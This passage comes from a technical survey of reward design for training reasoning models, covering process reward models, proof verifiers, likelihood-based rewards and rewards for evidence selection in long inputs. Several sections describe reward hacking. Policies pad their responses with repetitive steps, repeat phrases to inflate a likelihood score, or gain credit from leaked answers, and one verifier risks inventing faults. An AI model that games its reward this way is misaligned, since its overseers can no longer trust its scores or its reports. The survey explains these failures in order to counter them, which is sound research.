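Suppose three steps have h values of 0.05, 0 and 0.2. Their rewards are −0.05, 0 and −0.22, which add up to −0.27. The score for the whole solution, S(T), is 0.95 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.76, and log 0.76 is also −0.27. The rewards therefore divide the log of that score among the steps, with most of the penalty going to the last one.

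Zhang and colleagues train the scorer on solutions from the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, which has labels for final answers and steps. If the answer is right, training raises S(T). If it is wrong, training lowers S(T) and raises the probability that the failure began at the labelled step. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the scorer picked a correct one 56.6% of the time. Without the labels for the first error, its accuracy fell to 38.2%, below the 44.8% achieved by choosing the most common answer. With a tenth of those labels, its accuracy was 47.6%.

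The full scorer ranked solutions modestly better than other step scorers did. On the same problems, an ordinary process reward model reached 54.6%. At least one of the 128 solutions was right for 90.2% of the problems, so even the best scorer failed to pick a right solution for many problems that had one.

Unlike a progress reward, this reward can never be positive, because S(t) can stay level or fall but cannot rise, even when the model finds the key idea. A step that advances the solution and one that restates the question can both earn zero. The method therefore trains a policy to avoid steps that ruin a solution, but not to choose the useful steps among the harmless ones.

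### Proofs without a final answer

Continuation-based labels need a final answer to check. Mathematical proof problems don't have one, because the problem states the conclusion and the task is to write the argument. DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's reasoning questions for this reason.

DeepSeek returned to them in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) with a learned verifier. The verifier reads a complete written proof, describes any problems, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for one with minor errors or missing details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. DeepSeek trained it to match scores from human experts. A verifier trained only to match scores could give the right score while inventing faults, so DeepSeek also trained a second model to check whether the reported faults were real, and included its judgement in the verifier's reward.

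DeepSeek then used the verifier's score as the main reward for training a model to write proofs. The model also had to assess its own proof, and it received a higher reward for an accurate assessment than for falsely claiming success. As the proofs improved, DeepSeek used extra computation to label those that were hard to verify, and trained the verifier on them. This addresses the problem in the *Math-Shepherd* experiment, where the scorer stayed fixed while the policy improved.

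DeepSeek reported a gold-medal-level score on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, and 118 out of 120 on the 2024 undergraduate Putnam competition when the model used a lot of computation per problem. The verifier scores the whole proof and does not reward individual steps in the chain of thought before it. The results are therefore good evidence that a learned judge of reasoning can work as a reward at large scale, but not that rewarding individual steps is necessary.

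*LeanPRM* (2026) bases its labels for individual proof steps on Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and trains a scorer that reads proofs written in ordinary language. The labels therefore do not depend on human judgement or on how often a particular model succeeds from a given point. The remaining difficulty is translation, because a formal check is reliable only to the extent that the formal statement matches the sentence it stands for.

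### Padding and repetition

Reinforcement learning usually maximises the sum of the rewards. If every acceptable step gets a positive score, a policy can increase the sum by writing more steps. In the primes example, repeating the restatement ten times would add 7.5 to the sum of the soft labels without bringing the model any closer to 77. Ranking solutions by the product of their step scores or by the lowest one avoids this problem, because extra steps can't raise either value.

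When Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with an ordinary process reward model, the reward rose quickly while accuracy declined, and the responses became extremely long and repetitive. A scorer based on comparing neighbouring steps failed in the same way.

One remedy is to change how the step scores are combined. A 2025 method called PURE values a solution by its lowest future step score instead of the sum, so padding does not raise its value. Conditional Reward Modeling also removes the benefit of padding, by making every reward zero or negative. The table compares these methods on six mathematics benchmarks. Each score is the percentage of problems solved in one attempt, and the last column gives the unweighted average of the six published figures.

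| Reward during training | Checks final answers | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | Average of six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | No | 71.6 | 10.0 | 36.9 |
| PURE | No | 76.0 | 26.6 | 42.2 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling | No | 77.8 | 43.3 | 48.5 |
| Final answer only | Yes | 76.2 | 30.0 | 43.7 |
| PURE and final answer | Yes | 82.4 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| Conditional Reward Modeling and final answer | Yes | 80.4 | 33.3 | 49.7 |

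The first and fourth rows compare an ordinary step scorer with a simple check of the final answer as rewards in training, a comparison missing from *Math-Shepherd*. The step scorer did much worse, even though the same type of scorer, trained on the same data, had beaten majority voting at ranking. The two better-designed step rewards removed most of this disadvantage, and both did better on average when combined with the answer check.

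Conditional Reward Modeling's lead over the answer check is less certain. The policy solved 13 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems when trained with this method alone but only 10 when trained with both, so differences of a few problems probably reflect chance. Another reason for doubt is that the policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, whose MATH-500 score rose by 21 points with random rewards in the experiments described earlier. Zhang and colleagues did not include a random reward or a policy from another model family in this comparison.

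The method also has a theoretical limit. Its reward derives from a 1999 result by Ng, Harada and Russell, which shows that adding the change in a suitable quantity to the reward at each step does not alter which policy is best. This protects a true reward from distortion, but the runs that did not check answers had none. Their total reward was the scorer's estimate of how likely the answer was to be right, so a policy that found a way to raise this estimate without solving the problem would still earn more reward.

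These remedies stop rewarding padding, but none of them penalizes it. A harmless digression leaves the lowest score unchanged under PURE, can earn zero under Conditional Reward Modeling, and counts as zero progress under progress-based rewards. Removing padding therefore requires a separate incentive for brevity.

### Why DeepSeek dropped process rewards

Some of the work on *Math-Shepherd* took place at DeepSeek, where its lead author was an intern. About a year later, *DeepSeek-R1* listed process reward models among the company's unsuccessful attempts. It says they are good at ranking responses and guiding a search, but that their benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning do not justify the extra computation.

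One objection is that steps are hard to define in general reasoning. Lightman and colleagues trained their model to put each step on its own line, which suits a ten-line solution better than a chain that repeatedly abandons an approach and returns to it. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes alternatives, including merging neighbouring steps, scoring every token, and dividing the text according to the model's confidence. Continuation-based labels also need no natural boundary, because a program can cut the chain anywhere and measure the chance of success from there. The objection therefore applies more to labels for correctness than to labels for progress.

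DeepSeek also says that judging whether an intermediate step is correct is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labelling does not scale. Agreement of 86% on school-level problems is weak evidence about chains of 30,000 tokens. Sampling also takes a lot of compute. R1-Zero produced about 5.3 million responses in training. If each had 50 steps, labelling them all with eight continuations per step would take more than 2 billion further samples. OmegaPRM, a 2024 method, needs fewer samples because it repeatedly halves the section of the chain it searches for the first error. In a chain of 64 steps, this takes about six checks instead of 64, provided that the chain does not later correct its mistake.

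The remaining objection is reward hacking, which DeepSeek considers inevitable once a learned model scores the steps. Retraining the scorer to keep up also complicates the whole process. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) likewise argues that process reward models bring back, at the level of steps, the "gameability and opacity" of learned rewards that outcome checks had removed. It proposes instead that a program check each step against a declared specification of what that kind of operation takes in and returns. Such a check needs no labels, and it can be exhaustive where it concerns only a step's structure. But the reasoning must be in a format that a program can read, and a correctly structured step can still be useless.

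The training curves of the ordinary scorers support DeepSeek on this point, though "inevitable" may be too strong. Zhang and colleagues' better scorer did not collapse during their runs, and *DeepSeekMath-V2* shows that DeepSeek later considered it worth retraining a verifier when no simple check existed.

### When every design failed

*Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Liu, Dhole and colleagues, 2025) reports a separate negative result. It uses two datasets. The first contains puzzles about the prices of restaurant dishes. Each statement relates two prices, and the model must follow a chain of 5 to 14 statements from a known price to the one in the question. In half of the puzzles, a link is missing, so the right answer is "Unknown". The second dataset asks whether a conclusion follows from a set of logical rules.

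On the price puzzles, GRPO with a reward for the final answer taught all three Qwen models (0.6 to 3 billion parameters) to answer "Unknown" every time. This answer is correct for half of the puzzles and involves no reasoning.

The researchers then tried many process rewards, dividing the chains by sentence, line or explicit tags. They rewarded the reasoning and the answer separately or blended the two rewards. The scores came from a language model acting as judge, from rules that compared intermediate values with the true ones, and from measures of the model's uncertainty. They found none of these effective for any model on either dataset. They add that a reward that seemed plausible for one kind of puzzle did not suit the other.

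The failure of the rule-based comparison is the most damaging result. The true price of every dish was known, so DeepSeek's main concern, the difficulty of labelling steps, can't explain it. But the result covers only small models and synthetic puzzles, and the paper describes these attempts in an appendix without giving scores. None of the designs it lists uses a scorer trained on step labels or rewards based on continuations.

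The main obstacle may instead have been that the models solved fewer than 1% of the answerable price puzzles before training. Continuation-based labels would also have worked poorly here, because a step's value can't be measured when practically every continuation fails. Two other changes did help. The 1.7-billion-parameter model reached 99.3% when the researchers added a correct solution to each group of responses, and 97.1% when they trained it first on puzzles with fewer dishes and then on the full ones. For problems far beyond a model's current ability, examples of success seem to matter more than dividing credit more finely among steps.

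### Process rewards in 2026

The evidence for step scorers is still strongest for ranking responses. In their survey, Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that step scorers often beat outcome scorers at choosing among responses when reliable step labels are available. They find the advantage less clear in reinforcement learning, where outcome rewards sometimes do better and step scorers are prone to severe reward hacking. They also warn that a scorer's accuracy on labelled steps may not predict how well it works for ranking or training, and that many scorers do worse on unfamiliar subjects, harder questions or differently formatted reasoning. Doing worse on unfamiliar reasoning is especially a problem in training, since the policy's reasoning changes as it learns.

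Step scores therefore tend to supplement a check of the final answer where one is available. *VeriGate*, for instance, uses them only as a fallback. OpenAI collected its 800,000 step labels the year before it released o1, but has not said whether it used step scores to train that model. Researchers are increasingly basing step scores on firmer evidence, such as the formal checks behind *LeanPRM*. Such scores matter most for proofs and other tasks without a checkable answer.

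## Rewarding reasoning that makes the right answer more likely

Many tasks have a known good answer that no program can check. A collection of theorems may include a proof of each one, for example, but a correct new proof will rarely match the stored one word for word. A developer can still train on such a reference answer by measuring how probable the model finds it after writing a chain. The basic reward is

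R = log p(a*|q,z)

where q is the question, z is the chain and a* is the reference answer. A chain is relevant, in this sense, if it makes the right answer more likely, and the model in training supplies the measurement itself.

### Computing the reward

After the model has written a chain, the program adds the reference answer to the end and runs the model once over the whole text. One pass is enough to get the probability of each answer token given everything before it, because the whole answer is already in the text. Researchers call this teacher forcing. The reward is the sum of the logarithms of those probabilities. This method doesn't require the model to write an answer or a checker to judge it.

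Suppose the reference answer is 8/15, which is three tokens long. After one chain, the model gives those tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.8. Their product is 0.36, so the reward is log 0.36, or −1.02. A chain that raises the product to 0.81 gets a reward of −0.21, which is closer to the maximum of zero.

A developer could subtract log p(a*|q), the score without a chain, from a chain's score to see whether the chain helped. But log p(a*|q) is the same for every chain written for one question, so it cancels out when an algorithm such as GRPO compares the chains in a group. If every chain in a group makes the right answer less likely than no chain would, training still favours the least harmful one.

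Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared this reward with several alternatives, including the 2025 methods VeriFree, RLPR and JEPO. The table applies some of these rewards to the three-token example and to an invented answer of 200 tokens, each with the same probability.

| Reward | Calculation | Three-token example | 200 tokens at 0.7 | 200 tokens at 0.8 |
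|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | Sum of the logarithms | −1.02 | −71 | −45 |
| Average log-probability | The same, divided by the number of tokens | −0.34 | −0.36 | −0.22 |
| Probability (VeriFree) | Product of the probabilities | 0.36 | about 10⁻³¹ | about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Average token probability (RLPR) | Mean of the probabilities | 0.73 | 0.7 | 0.8 |

The VeriFree reward is the average right-or-wrong reward a model would get by sampling many answers after the same chain. If the correct answer has probability 0.36, about 36% of those answers would be right. Using the average removes the randomness of sampling a single answer. For long answers, though, the product of the token probabilities is so small that every chain's reward is close to zero. Raising every token's probability from 0.7 to 0.8 in a 200-token answer barely changes the VeriFree reward, while the log-probability rises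 by about 27. GRPO would magnify such tiny differences by dividing by the standard deviation, but Kwiatkowski and colleagues used an algorithm that only subtracts the average reward of the other chains.

JEPO averages the probabilities that a group of chains gives the right answer, then takes the logarithm. Suppose four chains give the right answer probabilities of 0.4, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. The logarithm of their average is −1.74, which is closer to the quantity in the opening section's formula than the average of their logarithms, −1.96. JEPO credits each chain with the difference between the group's figure and the figure without that chain, so the good chain gets 0.56 and each of the others gets −0.13.

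The direction of the update for the basic reward again has two parts:

log p(a*|q,z) × ∇ log p(z|q) + ∇ log p(a*|q,z)

The part for the chain works like any other reward. The part for the answer is supervised fine-tuning on the reference answer, unweighted by any reward, so the model is trained to give the right answer after every chain it writes, however bad. This can teach the model to ignore its own reasoning, as can an outcome reward for a right answer after a faulty chain. Some methods leave out the answer part and use the probabilities only as a score.

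### Rewarding thoughts during pretraining

Quiet-STaR, a 2024 successor to STaR, was an early version of this idea. It trained a model to write short thoughts while reading ordinary text, and rewarded thoughts that made the text that followed easier to predict. It needed no questions or reference answers, because the next words of the document served as the answer.

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, applied a similar reward in the last phase of pretraining. At a chosen point in a document, the model writes several thoughts and predicts the next token after each. A thought's reward is

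log p(next token | text so far, thought) − log p̄(next token | text so far)

Here p̄ comes from a lagging copy of the model, which predicts without first writing a thought. After every update, each parameter in the copy becomes 99.9% of its old value plus 0.1% of the current model's value. A frozen copy would fall too far behind for a fair comparison, while a copy with no lag would push the difference towards zero and encourage degenerate strategies.

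Suppose, with invented numbers, that a textbook contains "the sum of the primes below 20 is" and the next token is "77". The lagging copy of the model gives "77" a probability of 0.02. A thought that raises this to 0.60 gets a reward of log(0.60/0.02), or about 3.4, and one that leaves it at 0.02 gets no reward. *Reinforcement Pre-Training* (2025) instead rewards only correct predictions, so a thought that raised the probability to 0.30 would usually get no reward. RLP would give that thought about 2.7.

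RLP trains the model only on its thought tokens, with no ordinary next-token training. Hatamizadeh and colleagues used about a billion tokens of text and picked one random point in each document. They compared this with continued pretraining, meaning ordinary next-token training on the same text. They then gave all versions of Qwen3-1.7B-Base the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. The table gives average accuracy in percent.

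| Version of the model | Mathematics | Science and general knowledge | Mathematics after further training | Science and general knowledge after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 24.4 | 34.5 | 34.3 | 42.4 |
| Continued pretraining | 30.8 | 32.0 | 34.6 | 42.7 |
| RLP | 31.7 | 39.7 | 36.0 | 45.7 |

RLP beat continued pretraining by about one point in mathematics and by much more in the other subjects. The published overall average rises from 30.3 to 36.0, but it includes the science results twice, scored in two ways. Writing thoughts takes extra computation, but Hatamizadeh and colleagues report that RLP stayed ahead when they gave ordinary pretraining 35 times as much data to compensate.

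A 12-billion-parameter Nemotron model improved even more, from 42.8% to 61.3%. Most of that lead disappeared after the later training stages, when the published scores, averaged in the same way, were 68.1% with RLP and 65.3% without it. The original model scored 54% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but 74% after the later stages alone. It probably lost many points at first because of the way it answered, and RLP may have corrected some of this early.

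### Results on short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained two 3-billion-parameter models that already followed instructions, one Llama and one Qwen, on two datasets of math problems with short answers, MATH (about 7,000 training problems) and DeepScaleR (about 39,000). The models wrote 32 chains per question, each up to 1,024 tokens long. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved when the model always chose the most likely answer token. Results for the reinforcement learning methods are averages of two runs.

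| Model and data | Before training | Right-or-wrong reward | Log-probability | Probability (VeriFree) | Average token probability (RLPR) | Fine-tuning on answers, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 17.1 | 42.7 | 43.3 | 44.2 | 44.0 | 14.4 |
| Qwen, MATH | 21.2 | 55.9 | 56.8 | 56.5 | 57.4 | 18.3 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 10.1 | 28.6 | 32.4 | 31.8 | 30.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 14.0 | 38.3 | 37.9 | 38.7 | 39.2 | 11.5 |

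All the rewards worked about equally well. Kwiatkowski and colleagues conclude that every likelihood-based reward beat the right-or-wrong reward at this group size, but log-probability scored slightly lower for Qwen on DeepScaleR, and most of the other gaps are under two points. With groups of four chains, JEPO also did about as well as plain log-probability. For short answers, a stored answer and the model's own probabilities can therefore replace a checker. The practical gain is modest because checkers already exist for these tasks.

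But when the models sampled their answers at random according to their probabilities, training with the right-or-wrong reward gave higher accuracy than training with log-probability. Llama scored 41.4% on MATH with the right-or-wrong reward and 34.7% with log-probability. For Qwen on DeepScaleR, the figures were 38.6% and 25.8%.

A small calculation shows why this could happen. Suppose that for some kind of question, answer A is right 60% of the time and answer B 40%, and the model cannot predict which is right in a given case. After a chain that settles on A, the model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01. After a chain that leaves the answer open, it gives A 0.6 and B 0.4.

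| Chain | Average probability of the right answer | Average log-probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Settles on A | 0.60 | −1.85 |
| Leaves it open | 0.52 | −0.67 |

Rewarding the plain probability of the right answer favours the chain that settles on A, while rewarding its logarithm favours the open chain, because the logarithm heavily penalises being confidently wrong. A model that always picks the most likely answer is right 60% of the time after either chain. If it samples its answer instead, its accuracy falls to 52% after the open chain.

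The same preference makes models trained with the log-probability reward much better at predicting the reference answers. Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured this by perplexity, which is 1 for perfect prediction and 2 if the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. For Llama on MATH, perplexity was 13.9 after training with the right-or-wrong reward, 7.1 with VeriFree's reward and 2.2 with the log-probability reward. It was 2.6 after supervised fine-tuning without a chain, so in mathematics the chain helped the model both reach the answer and predict it.

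### Long answers and disappearing chains

The long-answer experiments used NuminaProof, a set of about 50,000 mathematical proofs, and about 50,000 general instructions with responses from the Alpaca dataset. Each table cell gives the perplexity of the reference answer (lower is better), followed by the average chain length in tokens. About five of those tokens are formatting, so a length of five means an empty chain.

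| Model and data | Before training | Log-probability | Probability (VeriFree) | JEPO | Fine-tuning, no chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, proofs | 3.62 (474) | 3.04 (9) | 3.62 (470) | 3.04 (34) | 3.04 (5) |
| Qwen, proofs | 3.27 (226) | 2.77 (5) | 3.27 (225) | 2.78 (14) | 2.77 (5) |
| Llama, instructions | 3.85 (134) | 2.56 (14) | 4.84 (59) | 2.57 (15) | 2.56 (5) |
| Qwen, instructions | 4.04 (84) | 2.44 (17) | 3.66 (17) | 2.45 (17) | 2.44 (5) |

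On proofs, the models learned almost nothing from VeriFree's reward, as expected, because the product of token probabilities is close to zero for long answers. Rewarding log-probability worked, but the models nearly stopped writing chains and performed about as well as models given ordinary fine-tuning. Without a chain, the update only fine-tunes the model on the reference answer. Rewarding average token probability led to similarly short chains, so the logarithm isn't the only cause.

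The chains also shrank at first on mathematics problems with short answers, but there they later grew again. By the end of training, Qwen's chains on MATH averaged 381 tokens, up from 222 at the start.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues traced the initial drop to the starting models. They sampled 1,000 chains for each of 100 problems. Within a single question, the right answer tended to have a lower log-probability after a longer chain. Across all proof questions together, the relationship between length and log-probability was slightly positive. But this kind of training compares chains only with others for the same question, so it pushed the models towards shorter ones.

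The researchers tried to stop the collapse by penalizing drift from the original model and, separately, by penalizing chains below a minimum length. Both penalties kept the chains longer but made the reference answers less probable. They also prepared a Llama model by fine-tuning it on reference answers placed after its own chains, so that it was used to answering after a chain. Its chains then settled at about 100 to 200 tokens, but the model still only matched fine-tuning.

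More training might change the result. The JEPO paper reports that its method eventually beat fine-tuning on long answers, after about ten times as much training and with larger batches. The long-answer experiments used smaller groups, with four chains instead of 32, but this is a less likely explanation for the result because groups of four also produced long, useful chains on short-answer mathematics.

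### When a chain is worth writing

Under this reward, a chain is useful if it makes the answer easier to predict by supplying something the model can't get from the question or the answer itself. A short numerical answer has no room for working, so a chain can help by providing the working.

A proof is different because it contains its own intermediate steps. Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the tenth line of the reference proof after reading the first nine, which already contain much of the work that a chain could do. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also suggest, but did not test, that the model can carry out hidden reasoning in its internal layers while it processes a long answer. An obvious test would use the same problems with answers of gradually increasing length.

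RLP also fits this pattern because it scores each thought on a single next token, which has as little room for intermediate steps as a short answer.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured how well the models predicted particular reference proofs, not whether they could write correct ones, so the collapse does not show that reasoning is useless for writing proofs. A chain that leads to a different valid proof makes the reference proof less likely, so this reward would discourage it. DeepSeekMath-V2 used a verifier's judgement as its reward, so any sound proof could earn credit. For long answers, the likelihood of one reference text seems a poor measure of what a chain contributes.

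### Rewarding new highs in the answer's probability

A single score for the whole chain doesn't locate the step that made the answer more likely. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models*, measure the reference answer's probability before the chain and again after each step. Their method, Marginal Information Gain, pays for a step only if the probability reaches a new high:

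reward for step k = max(0, ℓ(k) − highest earlier ℓ)

Here ℓ(k) is the log-probability of the reference answer after step k, divided by the answer's length in tokens. Suppose the answer is one token long and its probability goes from 0.10 to 0.30, then to 0.25, and then to 0.60.

| Point in the chain | Probability of the right answer | Change in log-probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chain | 0.10 | | |
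| After step 1 | 0.30 | +1.10 | 1.10 |
| After step 2 | 0.25 | −0.18 | 0 |
| After step 3 | 0.60 | +0.88 | 0.69 |
| Total | | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Step 3 receives a reward of log(0.60/0.30), or 0.69, because the rise from 0.25 to 0.30 only makes up for the drop in step 2. If the method rewarded every rise and ignored the falls, the total would be 1.97, and a model could increase its reward by repeatedly lowering the probability and restoring it.

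The total is always the highest value minus the starting value. If a fourth step ruined the solution and the probability fell to 0.05, the total would still be 1.79. Wang and colleagues therefore add separate rewards for the right answer and the required format, and some supervised fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses.

Despite its name, the main version gives every step in a chain the same credit. It adds up the step rewards, compares the totals within a group and, like GRPO, assigns the same advantage to every reasoning token in a chain. Wang and colleagues also tried dividing the credit among the steps. That version averaged 64.4% on their text benchmarks, compared with 64.9% for the matching version without the division, a difference too small to show which is better.

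The measurement takes little compute compared with the sampled continuations of the previous section. In a timing test with a 3-billion-parameter model, it added about 7% to training time. However, it gives the chance of answering correctly straight away, not after more reasoning, so a step that sets up a good plan may not raise the score yet. On 225 partial solutions to GSM8K problems, the score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the success rate of 32 sampled continuations, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The score is therefore useful, but it ranks many steps in the wrong order.

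The table gives average accuracy on four text benchmarks after training Qwen2.5 models on general questions.

| Reward | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 60.1 | 69.8 |
| Right answer and format | 63.9 | 70.8 |
| Likelihood after the whole chain | 60.5 | Not reported |
| New highs and format, no check of the answer | 63.0 | Not reported |
| Full method | 65.1 | 73.5 |

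Rewarding new highs worked better than scoring the chain once at the end, but it beat a check of the final answer only when combined with that check. In separate tests that used the same kind of task for training and testing, the full method beat GRPO on all eight datasets, by 2.2 to 11 points. Each figure comes from a single run, so the consistency across datasets is better evidence than any one gap.

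In two hand-picked examples, writing many steps seems to have helped the trained model on one problem and hurt it on the other. On a problem that required two rounds of adding up divisors, the trained model worked through 20 steps and got the right answer, while the GRPO model stopped after the first round. On an algebra problem, the trained model split the work into 19 small steps and made a sign error, while the GRPO model solved it in five.

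### Weighting single tokens

In *GeneralThinker*, Piao and Park (2026) score each response by the log-likelihood of the reference answer, then adjust the credit of individual tokens. They show the model the question and the right answer and measure the probability of each token in its chain. They compare this with the token's probability under the original model, which sees only the question. In the cafeteria problem, "3 + 6" should become more probable once the prompt includes the answer, 9, so those tokens would get extra credit.

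Without limits, these adjustments made training unstable and lowered average accuracy on general benchmarks from 36.4% to 34.3%. Piao and Park therefore cap extreme values and prevent an adjustment from making a positive advantage negative. With their preferred setting, a token's advantage can differ from the response's by at most 10%.

| Training of a Qwen2.5 model | Mathematics and science | General knowledge |
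|---|---|---|
| None | 28.8 | 31.2 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 31.5 | 34.6 |
| Likelihood reward | 31.5 | 36.4 |
| Likelihood reward with token weights | 34.0 | 37.0 |

The likelihood reward alone matched the right-or-wrong reward in mathematics and science and beat it by nearly two points on general knowledge. Wang and colleagues, in contrast, found weak results for whole-chain likelihood. One reason may be that Piao and Park always took the most likely token at test time, while Wang and colleagues sampled. Sampling also hurt log-probability training in the Meta experiments.

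The evidence for the token weights is weaker. More than half of their 2.5-point gain in mathematics and science comes from AMC23, a set of 40 competition problems on which the model solved 12 instead of 8. Such a large effect from adjustments of at most 10% would be surprising, so this result needs repeating.

*FIPO* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, weights tokens by their influence on what follows, without using the reference answer's probability at all. The name stands for Future-KL Influenced Policy Optimization. For each token, the algorithm measures how much training has changed its probability:

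change = log p(token | current model) − log p(token | model that wrote the response)

A token's influence is its own change plus the changes of all later tokens, with more distant tokens counting less. For example, if the weight halved with every token, changes of 0.10, 0.20 and −0.04 would give the first token an influence of 0.10 + 0.10 − 0.01, or 0.19. The algorithm uses this number, within limits, to scale the token's share of the response's advantage. Without safeguards, a training run broke down at around step 70, so the Qwen team excludes tokens whose probability has increased more than about tenfold.

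The team trained Qwen2.5-32B-Base once with FIPO and once with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, on the same mathematics questions. With DAPO, the chains levelled off at about 4,000 tokens, and accuracy on the 2024 AIME levelled off at 50%. With FIPO, the chains grew to more than 10,000 tokens, and accuracy peaked at 58% before settling at about 56%. On the 2025 exam, accuracy rose from 38% to 43%, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen team makes AI models think deeper with new algorithm*. The FIPO model also began to recheck its answers using other methods, while the DAPO model usually stopped at its first answer.

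A high influence value means that training is making the text after a token more probable. It doesn't show that the token caused this, since the algorithm never removes the token to see what would change, or that the token made the right answer more likely. An early digression can score highly if training is reinforcing the rest of a successful response. The final answer still decides whether a token receives credit or blame, and the influence changes only the amount. The formula measures only whether training is reinforcing a line of reasoning, although The Decoder writes that tokens which start a productive line get a bigger share of the reward.

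The gain may also come partly from longer chains, since accuracy and chain length rose together. The tests covered only mathematics, and training used one set of questions.

### Leaked answers, other wordings and the model's own mistakes

Chains often state the answer before the model gives its final answer. A chain that ends with "so the total is 77" makes "77" almost certain, whether the model added the primes or guessed, so the likelihood reward is nearly the same in both cases. With Marginal Information Gain, a lucky guess in the first step could raise the right answer's probability to 0.95, and even a perfect derivation after that would receive almost no reward.

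The model can't copy the reference answer because it doesn't see it while writing its chain, and the logarithm penalizes wrong guesses heavily. The risk is greater when a method shows the model the answer to calculate rewards. GeneralThinker's special prompt makes words that give the answer away more probable, so they can gain credit. Piao and Park acknowledge this and add that their token scores may not reflect what each token contributed to the right answer.

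A correct chain can also earn a low reward because it leads the model to write the answer in a different form, such as "1.6" when the stored answer is "8/5". Wang and colleagues had a larger model write up to five equivalent forms of each answer in the MATH training set, and scored each chain by the most probable form. Accuracy rose from 60.5% to 61.4%, a small gain from a single comparison. This method suits numbers and short expressions, but no list could cover all the ways of writing a proof or an explanation.

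The reward also depends on how likely the model being trained rates the right answer. If the model can work out the answer from the question alone, even a faulty chain of reasoning can earn close to the maximum reward. Wang and colleagues note that an invalid step can earn credit whenever it makes the reference answer more likely, and the same step may get a different score later in training. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, warn more generally that rewards become easier to exploit as they rely less on independent evidence.

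A fixed reference answer protects against one simple exploit, because the model can change the chain but not the text that the program scores. If the reward were the likelihood of the model's own response, the model could raise it by writing predictable text. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) rewarded responses for being likely given the user's request, and the model began to repeat phrases. They fixed this by giving a bonus only when a response's likelihood fell within a range set by the original model's responses.

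The right answer can also be likely for reasons unrelated to the evidence supplied. For questions about images, Wang and colleagues compare the answer's probability with the real image and with a blank one, and reduce the reward if the image makes little difference. In their 3-billion-parameter model, this raised average accuracy on four image benchmarks from 56.1% to 59.0%, although accuracy on charts fell by 0.9 points. The comparison shows that the answer depends on the image, but not which part of the image the model used.

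## Rewarding the use of relevant passages in a long input

When the input is a contract, a book or a collection of code files, the answer may depend on a few passages out of hundreds, and the model has to find them before reasoning from them. In this section, relevance means drawing on those passages.

### Why the final answer teaches selection so slowly

Suppose a question needs three passages, and the model selects each with probability 0.2, independently of the others. It selects all three in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of rollouts. If only those rollouts end in a right answer, about 12% of groups of 16 rollouts contain a success. In the other 88% of groups, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing, even though nearly half of the rollouts selected at least one of the right passages.

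Chen, Shieh and Bing (2026), in *LongRLVR*, turned this into a formal argument. They treat a response as two stages, in which the model first selects a set of passages and then answers. Let p be the probability of selecting one particular evidence passage. The push that an outcome reward gives towards selecting it is

p(1 − p) × (average reward with the passage − average reward without it)

In the example, the average reward without the passage is zero. With it, the reward is 1 only if the model also selected the other two, which happens 4% of the time, so the push is 0.16 × 0.04, or 0.0064. If the question needed five passages, the push would be about 0.00026. Chen and colleagues prove that the push is at most p(1 − p) times the most that the passage can add to the reward, times the probability that the rest of the selection makes the passage useful. For questions that need many passages,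 this probability starts out close to zero, so they call the learning signal "vanishing".

Their remedy is to reward each evidence passage separately when it is selected, whether or not the others are selected too. This adds a push equal to p(1 − p) times the size of that reward. If each of the three passages earns a third of a point, the added push is about 0.053, eight times the push from the answer.

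The proof describes a slow start more than a permanent obstacle. If the model selected each evidence passage half the time, a group of 16 would contain at least one success 88% of the time, and the outcome reward would work well. The proof also leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which magnifies rare successes but makes no difference in a group that has none. A more serious simplification is the assumption that the expected reward depends only on which evidence passages the model selected. In practice, the whole document stays in the input while the model writes its answer, so the model can use a passage it never selected.

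The training curves still fit the argument. With only an outcome reward, the share of evidence passages the model found soon stopped rising, and the answer reward levelled off with it.

### Rewarding the passages that the model names

LongRLVR splits its training documents into 64 numbered passages and has the model list the numbers of the useful ones before answering. A program then compares this list with a stored one.

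One training question asks why the Mehrikans, a people in J. A. Mitchell's novel *The Last American*, disappeared despite winning a naval battle against a European fleet. The stored list consists of passages 3 and 29, which describe the changes in climate that destroyed them, passage 59, which attributes the war to their greed, and passage 61, which describes the battle.

Two measures describe how well a model's list matches the stored one. Precision is the share of the named passages that are on the stored list, and recall is the share of the stored list that the model named. Rewarding recall alone would invite the model to name all 64 passages, since that always gives a perfect score. The F-score combines the two:

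F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

With β = 1, the two count equally, and the result is called F1. Chen and colleagues set β to 2, which gives recall more weight, because missing one essential passage can ruin an answer while an extra one usually does less harm. The full reward is

answer + 0.1 × F + 0.9 × answer × F

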